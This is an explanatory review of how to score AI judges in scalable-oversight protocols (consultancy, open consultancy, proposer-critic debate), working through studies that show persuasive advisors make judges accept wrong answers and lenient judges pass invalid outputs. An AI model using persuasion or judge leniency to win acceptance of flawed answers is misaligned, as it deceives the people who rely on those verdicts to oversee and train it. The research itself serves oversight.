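# Choosing metrics for AI judges when oversight protocols shift base rates

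## What does an AI judge do, and which base rates matter?

An AI judge is a language model that reads a proposed answer to a problem and rules it correct or incorrect. Researchers measure how good a judge is by comparing its rulings with labels they trust, and they usually summarize the comparison in one number, such as accuracy. That number can change even when the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not, because it also depends on what share of the answers were right and how readily the judge rules an answer correct. The procedure around the judge can change both.

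*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives an example. A programming-contest task gives two whole numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or the word "No" if no such tree exists. Qwen3.5-122B, a large open-weight model, wrote a program that printed "No" whenever s was smaller than n. But the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so for values of s from n to 2n − 2 the program printed "Yes" and a tree with the wrong sum. It passed 4 of 10 hidden tests. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B, judged the program from the problem and the code alone. It worked through the three sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program.

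In another run, the same judge ruled on the same program after a debate between its author and a critic. This time the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw the program return a tree with sum 5, and rejected it with a stated confidence of 0.95. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with the lower-bound argument. In the transcript, the critic's working does reach 2n − 1, but its official stance was that the program was correct, and the judge marked the critic wrong as well.

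Developers commonly use such verdicts to score a model, reporting the fraction of its responses to a set of questions that a judge calls correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the judge's own errors bias this fraction, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns against reading raw judge scores as unbiased estimates of a model's accuracy. Verdicts can also serve as rewards in training. Elasky and colleagues treat accepting a wrong answer as the more serious error there, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, while rejecting a good answer only withholds one.

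Judges also matter for answers that people cannot check themselves. Research on this problem, called scalable oversight, typically uses a weak model in place of the human who supervises a stronger one. The LessWrong post *Debate with self play best of n optimization* states the worry behind much of this work, which is that models may become more convincing faster than they become more accurate on questions that are hard to verify.

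### What the judge sees

An oversight protocol determines who speaks to the judge before it rules. In the simplest protocol, answer-only judging, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed answer. Elasky and colleagues call this "opening-only consultancy", a slightly misleading name, since no advisor argues for anything.

Consultancy adds one advisor, a model that argues for one answer. In assigned consultancy, the experimenter chooses which answer. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave each question one right and one wrong answer and ran the consultancy twice, with the advisor defending a different answer each time. The judge questioned the advisor over several rounds and then picked an answer. On reading-comprehension tasks, only the advisor could see the source text, as in the earlier experiments of Khan, Hughes,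 Valentine and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. On mathematics, science and logic tasks, the judge and advisor had the same information. Kenton and colleagues meant the even split between right and wrong answers to simulate a bad case of training on human feedback, in which the feedback cannot distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

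In open consultancy, the advisor chooses which side to argue. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed it as a more informative baseline for debate research. He argued that if true claims are easier to argue for than false ones, an advisor trained to be convincing does best by picking the truth. Commenters doubted the premise, since a judge without expertise may find a good unanswered case for a falsehood just as persuasive. The two experimental groups built the protocol differently. Kenton and colleagues reused runs in which the advisor had been assigned a side, keeping those where the assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly. Elasky and colleagues had the advisor write an answer from scratch and then defend it.

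Proposer-critic debate adds a second speaker. A proposer writes an answer, a critic reads it and says whether it agrees, both give two rounds of speeches, and the judge rules on the proposer's answer. The critic is free to agree, unlike the two debaters in the older format, who must defend opposite answers whatever they "believe".

### The table of verdicts

Scoring a judge requires a separate source of truth, usually hidden tests for programs and an exact match with a stored solution for puzzles. Once every answer has a label, each verdict falls into one of four cells. The table below shows 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the same error rates in its example.

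| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Answer is wrong | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

A "positive" is an answer that the judge accepts as correct. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the fraction of correct answers that the judge accepts, here 63 of 70, or 90%. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the fraction of wrong answers that it rejects, 21 of 30, or 70%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of wrong answers that it accepts, 9 of 30, or 30%. Accuracy is the fraction of all verdicts that are right, 63 plus 21 out of 100, or 84%.

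TPR and TNR each stay within one row of the table, so adding more wrong answers of the same kind to the pool leaves both where they were. Accuracy mixes the rows. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, write it as an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each kind of answer is:

accuracy = share correct × TPR + (1 − share correct) × TNR

If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, its accuracy on a pool with 70 correct answers in 100 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, or 84%. With only 20 correct answers in 100, its accuracy falls to 74%, although it treats each kind of answer the same way as before.

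Every count in the table depends on the labels, which can be wrong. BigCodeBench contains 1,140 Python tasks, and an automated review by Elasky and colleagues flagged quality problems in 646 of them. One task describes a range of dates as including its first and last days, so 1 to 10 January should count as ten days, but its test requires nine. Two debaters wrote programs that return ten, the judge accepted them, and the test failed them. The table would count these as false positives even though the judge had read the task correctly. In earlier experiments on the uncorrected benchmark, the same group measured an FPR of 90% under debate and 30% under answer-only judging. They attribute the inflation to faulty specifications and tests.

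### Two base rates

"Base rate" can refer to either set of totals in the table. The row totals give the share correct, also called prevalence, which is the fraction of answers given to the judge that are correct, here 70%. The pool of answers determines this share before the judge reads any of them. The column totals give the acceptance rate, the fraction of answers that the judge rules correct, rightly or wrongly, here 72%. Kenton and colleagues report the acceptance rate as the advisor's win rate, meaning how often the judge sides with the answer the advisor defends.

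The acceptance rate depends on the pool and on the judge together. Accepted answers come from two places, the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong ones that it lets through, so:

acceptance rate = share correct × TPR + (1 − share correct) × FPR

For the table, this is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The result happens to be close to the true 70% because the judge rejects 7 correct answers and accepts 9 wrong ones, so the two errors nearly cancel. On a pool with 20% correct answers, the same judge accepts 42%, more than double the true share. On a pool with 90% correct answers, it accepts 84%, which is too few. A developer who ranked models by the fraction judged correct would see a gap of 42 points between those two pools instead of the true 70. The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between TPR and FPR, which is 0.6 for this judge. If a judge accepted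 right and wrong answers equally often, that difference would be zero and every model would get the same score.

### How a protocol moves the share correct

In assigned consultancy, the advisor defends the right answer in exactly half of the runs, whereas in open consultancy it chooses which answer to defend. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the advisor chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading-comprehension questions, 84% of the questions without a source text and 71% of those with images. A judge that accepts whatever the advisor defends, without evaluating any arguments, would therefore be 50% accurate in assigned consultancy and 88% accurate in open consultancy on the reading-comprehension questions.

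An even split keeps accuracy comparable across protocols, and older debate research relied on this. In the comments under a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a researcher familiar with the earlier experiments said his group had used accuracy because consultancy and debate both started from 50/50. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replied that their own setting doesn't guarantee an even split. Their proposers write their own answers, so the share of correct answers depends on the proposer. It is 60.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and 73.7% for Qwen3.5-122B on contest programming. The share varies across pairs of models, but within a pair they mostly reuse the same answers under every protocol, which keeps it constant for the comparisons that matter most to them.

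The share can also change for practical reasons. A commenter on *Open consultancy* pointed out that an overseer who concentrates on the cases a model gets wrong pushes the mix of right and wrong answers back towards 50/50, even if the model is right most of the time.

In the simplest case, only the shares of correct and wrong answers change, and the judge treats each kind as before. Statisticians call this label shift. Switching from assigned to open consultancy changes more than the shares. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did about equally well in both when the advisor defended a correct answer, but worse in open consultancy when it defended a wrong one. They suspect that the questions an advisor gets wrong on its own are harder than average, whereas assigned errors fall on easy and hard questions alike. If so, the switch changed the kind of wrong answers the judge saw as well as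 their number, and the judge's FPR rose with that change.

### How a protocol moves the acceptance rate

A persuasive argument can change a judge's verdicts even when the pool of answers stays the same. ARC-AGI-2 consists of grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new grid. Elasky and colleagues had Opus 4.6 answer 119 of these puzzles, and it got 72 right. The older Opus 4.5 judged each answer twice, once without an argument and once after Opus 4.6 had argued for the answer. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they published.

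| | Answer-only judging | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 47 of 72 | 69 of 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 19 of 47 | 33 of 47 |
| Acceptance rate | 55% | 86% |

The advocacy changed 39 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 3 the other way. TPR rose from 65% to 96%, and FPR rose from 40% to 70%. The judge accepted many more answers but became hardly any better at telling correct ones from incorrect ones, since the gap between TPR and FPR grew only from 25 points to 26.

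The acceptance rate can also change because a judge has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the contest-programming pool, the judge accepted 86.4% of answers under open consultancy and 79.0% under debate, according to replies by Elasky and colleagues below their forum post. In their paper, TPR stayed at about 95% under both protocols, while FPR fell from roughly 61% to roughly 33%, so almost the whole drop in acceptance came from wrong answers that the judge stopped accepting. Without both TPR and FPR, we could not distinguish this from a judge that had become stricter with right and wrong answers alike.

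A metric that does not depend on the share of correct answers can still depend on the judge's acceptance rate. TPR, for example, is unaffected by the mix of the pool, yet a judge that accepts every answer scores 100%, and on the ARC puzzles one-sided advocacy raised TPR by 31 points on unchanged answers. Baygin and colleagues sort 22 metrics by whether they stay fixed when the class mix changes, and they limit the claim to cases where TPR and TNR themselves do not change. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is among the metrics that stay fixed, so a larger share of correct answers does not by itself change it. But an argument that makes the judge more lenient changes TPR and TNR, and so can change balanced accuracy.

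## How do one-sided arguments change what judges accept?

Most consultancy experiments before 2026 gave the judge two answers, one right and one wrong, and an advisor who defended one of them. The terms above still apply if we treat the defended answer as the proposed one, which the judge accepts by siding with the advisor. The TPR is then how often judges side with an advisor who is right, and the FPR is how often they side with one who is wrong. Researchers usually report accuracy as the main result. Several also split it by whether the advisor was right, which lets readers tell whether the arguments made judges better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones or only more likely to agree with the advisor.

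### Advisors with an assigned side

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested human judges on questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The 19 participants, including 12 from New York University's debate team, took turns as advisors and judges. Advisors could reveal short verified quotations from the story, and the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. In a consultancy, a single advisor defended one answer, which had an even chance of being wrong. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates between humans and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human advisor.

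Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers about equally often, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% implies that they sided with honest consultants about 88% of the time. Gullibility explains only some of the errors. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate would have had every reason to quote that evidence.

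The pattern reversed when GPT-4 was the consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, so they sided with it in fewer than half of the sessions. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie gives judges strong evidence that the answer is wrong, while an honest consultant can never quite remove the suspicion that it is lying. But there were only 76 of these sessions, and the difference is about five verdicts, which could be chance.

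The experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* used the same collection of stories and a more persuasive advisor. Khan and colleagues sampled 16 versions of each argument from GPT-4-Turbo and kept the one that the model found most convincing when prompted to act as a judge without access to the story. Their 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions and were 88% accurate in debate and 78% accurate in consultancy. That 78% is close to the 80% that human judges achieved with GPT-4 as consultant in the earlier study, but the pattern of acceptance was the opposite, with judges now struggling when the consultant was wrong. The selection for persuasiveness is a likely reason, although the models and prompts also differed.

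The consultancy score in these experiments averages judges' accuracy when consultants defend the right answer with their accuracy when consultants defend the wrong one. With human judges, the side was random in each session, so some judges met more consultants defending wrong answers than others did, and a plain average over sessions would have depended on that draw. Weighting the two sides equally removes this dependence, but the combined score doesn't show which side the errors come from. A score of 78% could come from 96% on one side and 60% on the other, or from 78% on both. Khan and colleagues also looked at the two sides separately and found that judges varied widely in how well they resisted consultants defending wrong answers, but much less in how they handled those defending right answers.

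Language models judging the same consultants were far less accurate than people, at 54%. With an even split of right and wrong consultants, the gap between TPR and FPR is twice the accuracy minus 1, so 54% accuracy means the judge sided with right consultants only 8 percentage points more often than with wrong ones.

The group then varied the consultant's persuasiveness, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. More sampling made consultants win more often, but it helped those with the wrong answer more, so accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues think this is because training on human feedback had already made the models good at defending true answers, leaving more room to improve on false ones. When the group fitted a line to accuracy and win rate, it also included the known endpoint of 50% accuracy for a consultant who always wins.

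In another of their tests, the judge saw verified quotations alone, arguments alone, or both. It was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy in both consultancy and debate, because any free text gave the advisor with the wrong answer more ways to persuade the judge.

### Judges who start with an opinion

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to favor either answer before the session began. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They took 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with skeptical ones. Each judge ruled a claim true or false, went through three rounds with GPT-4o acting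 either as two opposed debaters or as one consultant with a randomly assigned side, and then ruled again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The consultant may have influenced judges more than the 1.4-point drop suggests. Judges ruled both before and after hearing the consultant, and the agreement rates below, calculated from the published counts, show how often they agreed with its position each time.

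| Judges | Agreed with a right consultant | Agreed with a wrong consultant | Accuracy, consultancy | Accuracy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62% → 84% | 39% → 63% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63% → 86% | 36% → 71% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical views | 61% → 82% | 42% → 53% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Judges agreed with the consultant's position in half of the sessions before they heard its argument and in 73% afterwards. They moved towards that position by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, which is close to a pure increase in leniency. Accuracy barely changed because the consultant was right in 218 sessions and wrong in 230, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

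Judges with mainstream views became much more willing to accept wrong claims, and the gap between their two agreement rates shrank from 27 points to 15. Among skeptical judges the gap grew from 19 points to 29, so one-sided advice seems to have made them better at telling true claims from false ones. The two groups differed most clearly in sessions where the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer. Skeptical judges kept their correct answer in 61% of these sessions, and mainstream judges in 39%.

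Judges whose views match the scientific consensus were easier to mislead than skeptical judges. They could still be misled because a general belief does not settle a narrow question. Someone who thinks that masks work may still hesitate over one of Rahman and colleagues' example claims, that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. The evidence for a real difference between the groups is weaker than the table suggests. Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant for mainstream judges but not for skeptical judges, for whom it was 4.7 points. A direct test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two protocols gave a p-value of 0.13.

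Judges who began with an opinion sometimes changed it. When the consultant argued against a judge's wrong answer, the judge switched to the right one 75% of the time. When the consultant defended the judge's wrong answer, only 19% of judges corrected it. In 14 of the 135 sessions where judge and consultant both began with the right answer, the judge switched to the wrong one after hearing the consultant's argument.

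### Advisors who choose their side

In assigned consultancy, the advisor must argue for the wrong answer half of the time, but few deployed models are wrong that often. Kenton and colleagues estimated what happens in open consultancy, where the advisor picks its own answer. They used nine sets of 128 questions each, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the advisor and four models of varying strength as judges. Judges were highly accurate when the advisor had chosen correctly and did badly when it had not. Kenton and colleagues describe the judge as equally convinced in both cases.

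Kenton and colleagues also tested open debate, in which the advisor faces an opponent who must defend the other answer. Judges sided with the advisor less often than in open consultancy. They were somewhat less accurate when the advisor was right and much more accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy still had higher overall accuracy on the reading-comprehension questions, because the advisor was mostly right and agreeing with it usually gave the correct answer. For training, Kenton and colleagues care more about the cases where the advisor is wrong, as Elasky and colleagues do.

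In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with people. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants answered alone, chatted with an OpenAI model, and then answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, had been right on exactly three of the four. They told participants only that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

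After the conversation, participants were right 71% of the time, up from about 55%. Copying the model's original answers would have scored 75%. Each participant saw exactly one question that the model had originally got wrong. They ended up right on 72 of those 192 questions, or 37.5%, which implies about 82% on the rest, so they accepted roughly 82% of the model's right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. The 37.5% overstates how often they resisted bad advice, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40 others, participants did notice a contradiction in the model's replies or work out the answer from them.

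Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation began. This group scored 73% and the other 69%, but Recchia and colleagues' preregistered tests found no reliable overall benefit. Those who had read both sides moved less towards the model's answer overall. They were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it had got right. If that holds up, reading both sides did more than make people less willing to accept the model's answer. But this result comes from an exploratory analysis, and each participant contributed only one question of the relevant kind.

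The second study gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. That group scored 73% and the other 74%, about the same as someone who accepted every answer unread. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%, with individual scores ranging from 50% to 90%.

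Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. The research left participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in the later part of the study, which paid $15 per correct answer. The checklist may also have contributed to the null result, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a layperson.

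### Leniency without an advocate

Judges can be lenient even when nobody is trying to persuade them. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts spent about 200 hours labeling the feedback from five of the models. Together with existing labels for a sixth, this gave almost 6,000 labeled items. About 7.5% of them were invalid, because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that did not exist.

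Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. The feedback included no argument for its own correctness. The judges' instructions included a warning that the feedback might be invalid, but also a statement that it came from a teaching assistant, which might have encouraged some trust.

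Accuracy hides the problem almost completely because only 7.5% of the items are invalid. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25% has an accuracy of 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25, or about 91%, while a program that accepted every item would score 92.5%. The accuracies below are calculated in the same way from the published rates.

| Judge | Valid feedback accepted (TPR) | Invalid feedback rejected (TNR) | Accuracy |
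|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |
| At the typical limits | 96% | 25% | 90.7% |
| Panel of 14, four votes reject | 95.5% | 30.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception among the 14 judges. It caught more than half of the invalid feedback, more than any other single judge, but it also rejected the most valid feedback. Because valid items outnumber invalid ones by about twelve to one in this pool, its strictness made it 9 points less accurate than a judge that caught less than half as many errors. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much harm an undetected error does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

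The panel in the third row uses a minority veto, the remedy that Jain and colleagues propose. A simple majority of 14 lenient judges is also lenient, and it rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Under the minority veto, four votes of "invalid" are enough to reject an item. This raises the TNR to 30.9% while keeping the TPR at 95.5%.

The panel was meant to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid, and the veto improved that estimate more than its TNR suggests. The worst single judge misjudged one model's share by 17.6 points. The majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or unreadable and the majority rule in effect counted them as votes against. After the researchers repaired most of these verdicts, the largest error fell to 4.8 points. With the veto it was 2.8 points, and the veto needed hardly any repair because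 it counts only explicit rejections. However, choosing the threshold of four required human labels, and a different task may need a different threshold.

All 14 judges accepted the same 26% or so of the invalid items, so even the strictest voting rule, which lets a single judge reject an item, would have let those through. For more precise estimates, Jain and colleagues used the human labels to estimate each judge's TPR and TNR and corrected for them. With labels for five models, this reduced the largest error to 1.2 points.

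### Why the findings differ

In most of these experiments, one-sided advice made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. The exceptions were GPT-4's unconvincing lies in 2023 and, less clearly, the skeptical COVID-19 judges, who became more lenient but also more discerning. Debate usually beat assigned consultancy, but it beat no advice much less consistently.

Some of the disagreement comes from what the judge can see. When only the advisors have the source text, a judge without help is close to guessing, and almost any verified quotation is useful. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped all but their weakest judge on such questions. When judge and debaters had the same information, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, human judges who reached the wrong answer had usually (in 67% of cases) seen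 a debate in which the honest debater picked poor quotations. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 failed debates on logic puzzles, where the judge had all the information, and traced 11 of them to the judge's faulty reasoning, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Access to the evidence is evidently not enough, and the freelancers who could use the internet to check GPT-4's answers still deferred to it.

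How the advisor gets its side also matters, partly because it changes what a sensible judge should do. If an advisor is wrong half of the time, its endorsement alone is no evidence that an answer is right. If it is right 75% of the time and the judge knows this, a judge with little knowledge of the subject should accept most of its answers. Participants who deferred to the model in the studies by Recchia and colleagues may have been biased, but they would have scored slightly higher by deferring every time. A high acceptance rate is therefore weaker evidence of a persuadable judge in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. Accepting wrong answers nearly as often as right ones does count against the judge.

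The judge's strength relative to the advisor also matters. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger model judges did clearly better than weaker ones in debates but hardly any better in consultancies. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge that Kenton and colleagues tried, did worse after a debate than on its own when no information was hidden from it. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, judged the COVID-19 claims with 70.7% accuracy after debates and about 52% after consultancies, barely above what it would have scored by always agreeing.

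A judge's own knowledge can also look like skill at evaluating arguments. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On the factual questions, participants who talked to the chatbot for more than one turn were less likely to be right. That fits a simple strategy in which people answer when they know and defer to the chatbot when they don't. This strategy works without any ability to spot a bad argument, and it should work less well as models come to know more than their judges.

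Judges also differ in how lenient they are before they hear any argument. The models that assessed student feedback already accepted almost everything, so an advocate could hardly have raised their TPR. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 2026 proposer-critic experiments, the judge initially rejected about a third of the correct answers, which left plenty of room for advocacy to raise acceptance.

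## When does accuracy fake an improvement or hide one?

An argument that makes a judge more lenient improves its verdicts on correct answers and worsens them on wrong ones. Its overall accuracy can then rise or fall, depending on how many answers of each kind are in the pool. Recall the formula for accuracy:

accuracy = share correct × TPR + (1 − share correct) × TNR

Suppose a new protocol changes the two rates by ΔTPR and ΔTNR while the answers stay the same. Accuracy then changes by

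Δaccuracy = share correct × ΔTPR + (1 − share correct) × ΔTNR

Setting this to zero and solving for the share correct gives the pool on which the new protocol leaves accuracy exactly where it was:

break-even share = −ΔTNR / (ΔTPR − ΔTNR)

A protocol that raises TPR by 10 points and lowers TNR by 30 improves accuracy only if more than 0.30 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 75%, of the answers are correct. It raises accuracy by 6 points on a pool with 90% correct answers and lowers it by 10 points on an evenly split pool. Two research groups could run the same judge with the same arguments and reach opposite conclusions because one of them used a better model to write the answers.

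A protocol that makes the judge stricter has the opposite effect, raising accuracy on pools below the break-even share. If a protocol improves both rates, accuracy rises on every pool, so the formula gives a value below 0 or above 1, or no value if the two improvements are equal.

The same change can also be written in another way:

Δaccuracy = Δbalanced accuracy + (share correct − ½) × (ΔTPR − ΔTNR)

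Balanced accuracy is the accuracy the judge would have on an evenly split pool, and the last term is the contribution of the uneven split. If TPR rises by as much as TNR falls, balanced accuracy doesn't change, so any change in accuracy comes entirely from the last term.

### The debate experiments of 2026

Elasky and colleagues published enough detail to check this on real verdicts. In each of five pairings, a stronger model wrote the answers and played both proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. Three pairings used CodeContests+, a set of programming-contest problems with improved hidden tests. The researchers sampled 1,000 of these problems and kept 976 after removing timeouts. The other two pairings used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

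The judge evaluated the answers in four formats: answer-only judging, open consultancy with two rounds of speeches, full proposer-critic debate, and a shortened debate that stopped after the critic's opening statement. In the full debate, both sides wrote simultaneously, so neither could see the other's speech for that round. With one exception, discussed below, the formats within a pairing used the same answers, so differences in verdicts come from what the judge read.

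Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges agree with the proposer. Macro-F1 is the average of one score for identifying correct answers and another for identifying wrong ones. The table shows debate's macro-F1 gain over consultancy, how often each model solved the tasks by itself, and how often the critic and the unaided judge misclassified the proposer's answers.

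| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Judge's errors, answer only | Critic's errors | Macro-F1 gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 22% | 11% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 24% | 9% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 37% | 22% | +15.7 points |
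| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 17% | 20% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 25% | 24% | −0.2 points |

The gains in the top three rows are statistically significant, although a simpler judge prompt roughly halved Qwen3.5-122B's gain. The gains in the last two rows are indistinguishable from zero, but those comparisons could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 and 5 points, so smaller gains remain possible.

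### Why debate helped some judges

Debate helped where the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, the critic's error rate was 11 to 15 points lower than the judge's. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic made more errors than its judge, and the other critic made almost as many as its judge. Elasky and colleagues also considered a more familiar explanation, that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. This was true of the debater in all five pairings, so it cannot explain why only three benefited.

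A better critic helps little if the judge doesn't check what the critic says. The researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the code or working through a test case. In the three successful pairings, judges had done their own checking in 78–100% of their correct verdicts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge had done so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% after debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%.

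In one gpt-oss transcript, for example, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of zero, where the right output was 1. The critic raised that input in its final speech but misstated what the program would print. The judge then drew up a verification table that included a special rule for zero, which the program did not contain, and accepted the program with a stated confidence of 0.99.

Further tests support this explanation. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy but stayed near 0.83 under debate. Debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, as we would expect if the critic mainly supplied ability that the smaller judge lacked. Extra text from the proposer's side did not have the same effect. Adding a second, independent consultant changed macro-F1 by 2 points in the larger Qwen pairing,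 which could be chance, and lowered it by almost 6 in the smaller one. In the successful pairings, the judge's verdict after the critic's opening statement matched its verdict after the full debate 94–99% of the time, so the later speeches contributed very little.

There were only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions were either both met or both unmet. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether a strong critic would help a judge that rarely checks, or whether a diligent judge would benefit from a mediocre critic. A single model also produced the figures on checking from the transcripts, without human review. Elasky and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis that fits their data.

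### What the Opus verdicts show

Elasky and colleagues report that debate cut the false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points compared with consultancy in the three successful pairings. They calculate this rate as a fraction of all verdicts; as a fraction of the wrong answers, it fell by 23 to 28 points.

The conversion requires the share of answers that are correct. This share can be calculated from the critic's results, which split the correct and incorrect answers into those the critic classified rightly and wrongly. If the share is the same in every format, combining these results with the judge's error percentages gives the verdict counts. For Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, the table below adds debate to the counts given earlier, and the counts reproduce the published macro-F1 gain. The other columns show the accuracies that the same TPR and TNR would produce on different pools of answers.

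| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy at 30% correct | At 50% (balanced accuracy) | At 60.5% (actual pool) | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 47 of 72 | 28 of 47 | 61% | 62% | 63% | 65% |
| Consultancy | 69 of 72 | 14 of 47 | 50% | 63% | 70% | 89% |
| Debate | 71 of 72 | 25 of 47 | 67% | 76% | 81% | 94% |

Consultancy raised accuracy by 7 points on the actual pool. The judge accepted 22 more correct answers and 14 more wrong ones, for a net gain of 8 correct verdicts. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. The other 6.3 points came from the judge accepting more answers in a pool where most were correct.

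The break-even share for this change is about 49%. On a pool with 30% correct answers, the same change in the two rates would lower accuracy by about 12 points. A proposer as strong as Opus 4.5 could produce such a pool, since Opus 4.5 solved only 28.8% of these puzzles by itself. This estimate holds only if the judge treats correct and wrong answers as it did here. A weaker proposer's mistakes might be easier to spot, which would make the loss smaller.

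The accuracy gain is also statistically weak. Consultancy changed 42 verdicts. Each change either corrected an error or introduced one, so a net gain of 8 means that 25 were corrections and 17 were new errors. Tossing a fair coin 42 times would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The increase in leniency is much harder to attribute to chance, since 39 of the 42 changes were towards acceptance.

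Debate improved both TPR and TNR relative to consultancy, so it would have been more accurate on any mix of correct and wrong answers. Compared with answer-only judging, it raised TPR by 33 points and lowered TNR by 6, so this judge would have been more accurate without debate only if fewer than 16% of the answers were correct.

### The other four pairings

The rates below come from the same calculation. The table omits consultancy for the weakest pairing because that run covered about 150 more problems than the others.

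| Debater and judge | Format | Acceptance rate | TPR | TNR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Answer-only | 70% | 84% | 59% | 76% | 71% |
| | Consultancy | 80% | 99% | 51% | 81% | 75% |
| | Debate | 71% | 100% | 78% | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Answer-only | 86% | 94% | 35% | 78% | 65% |
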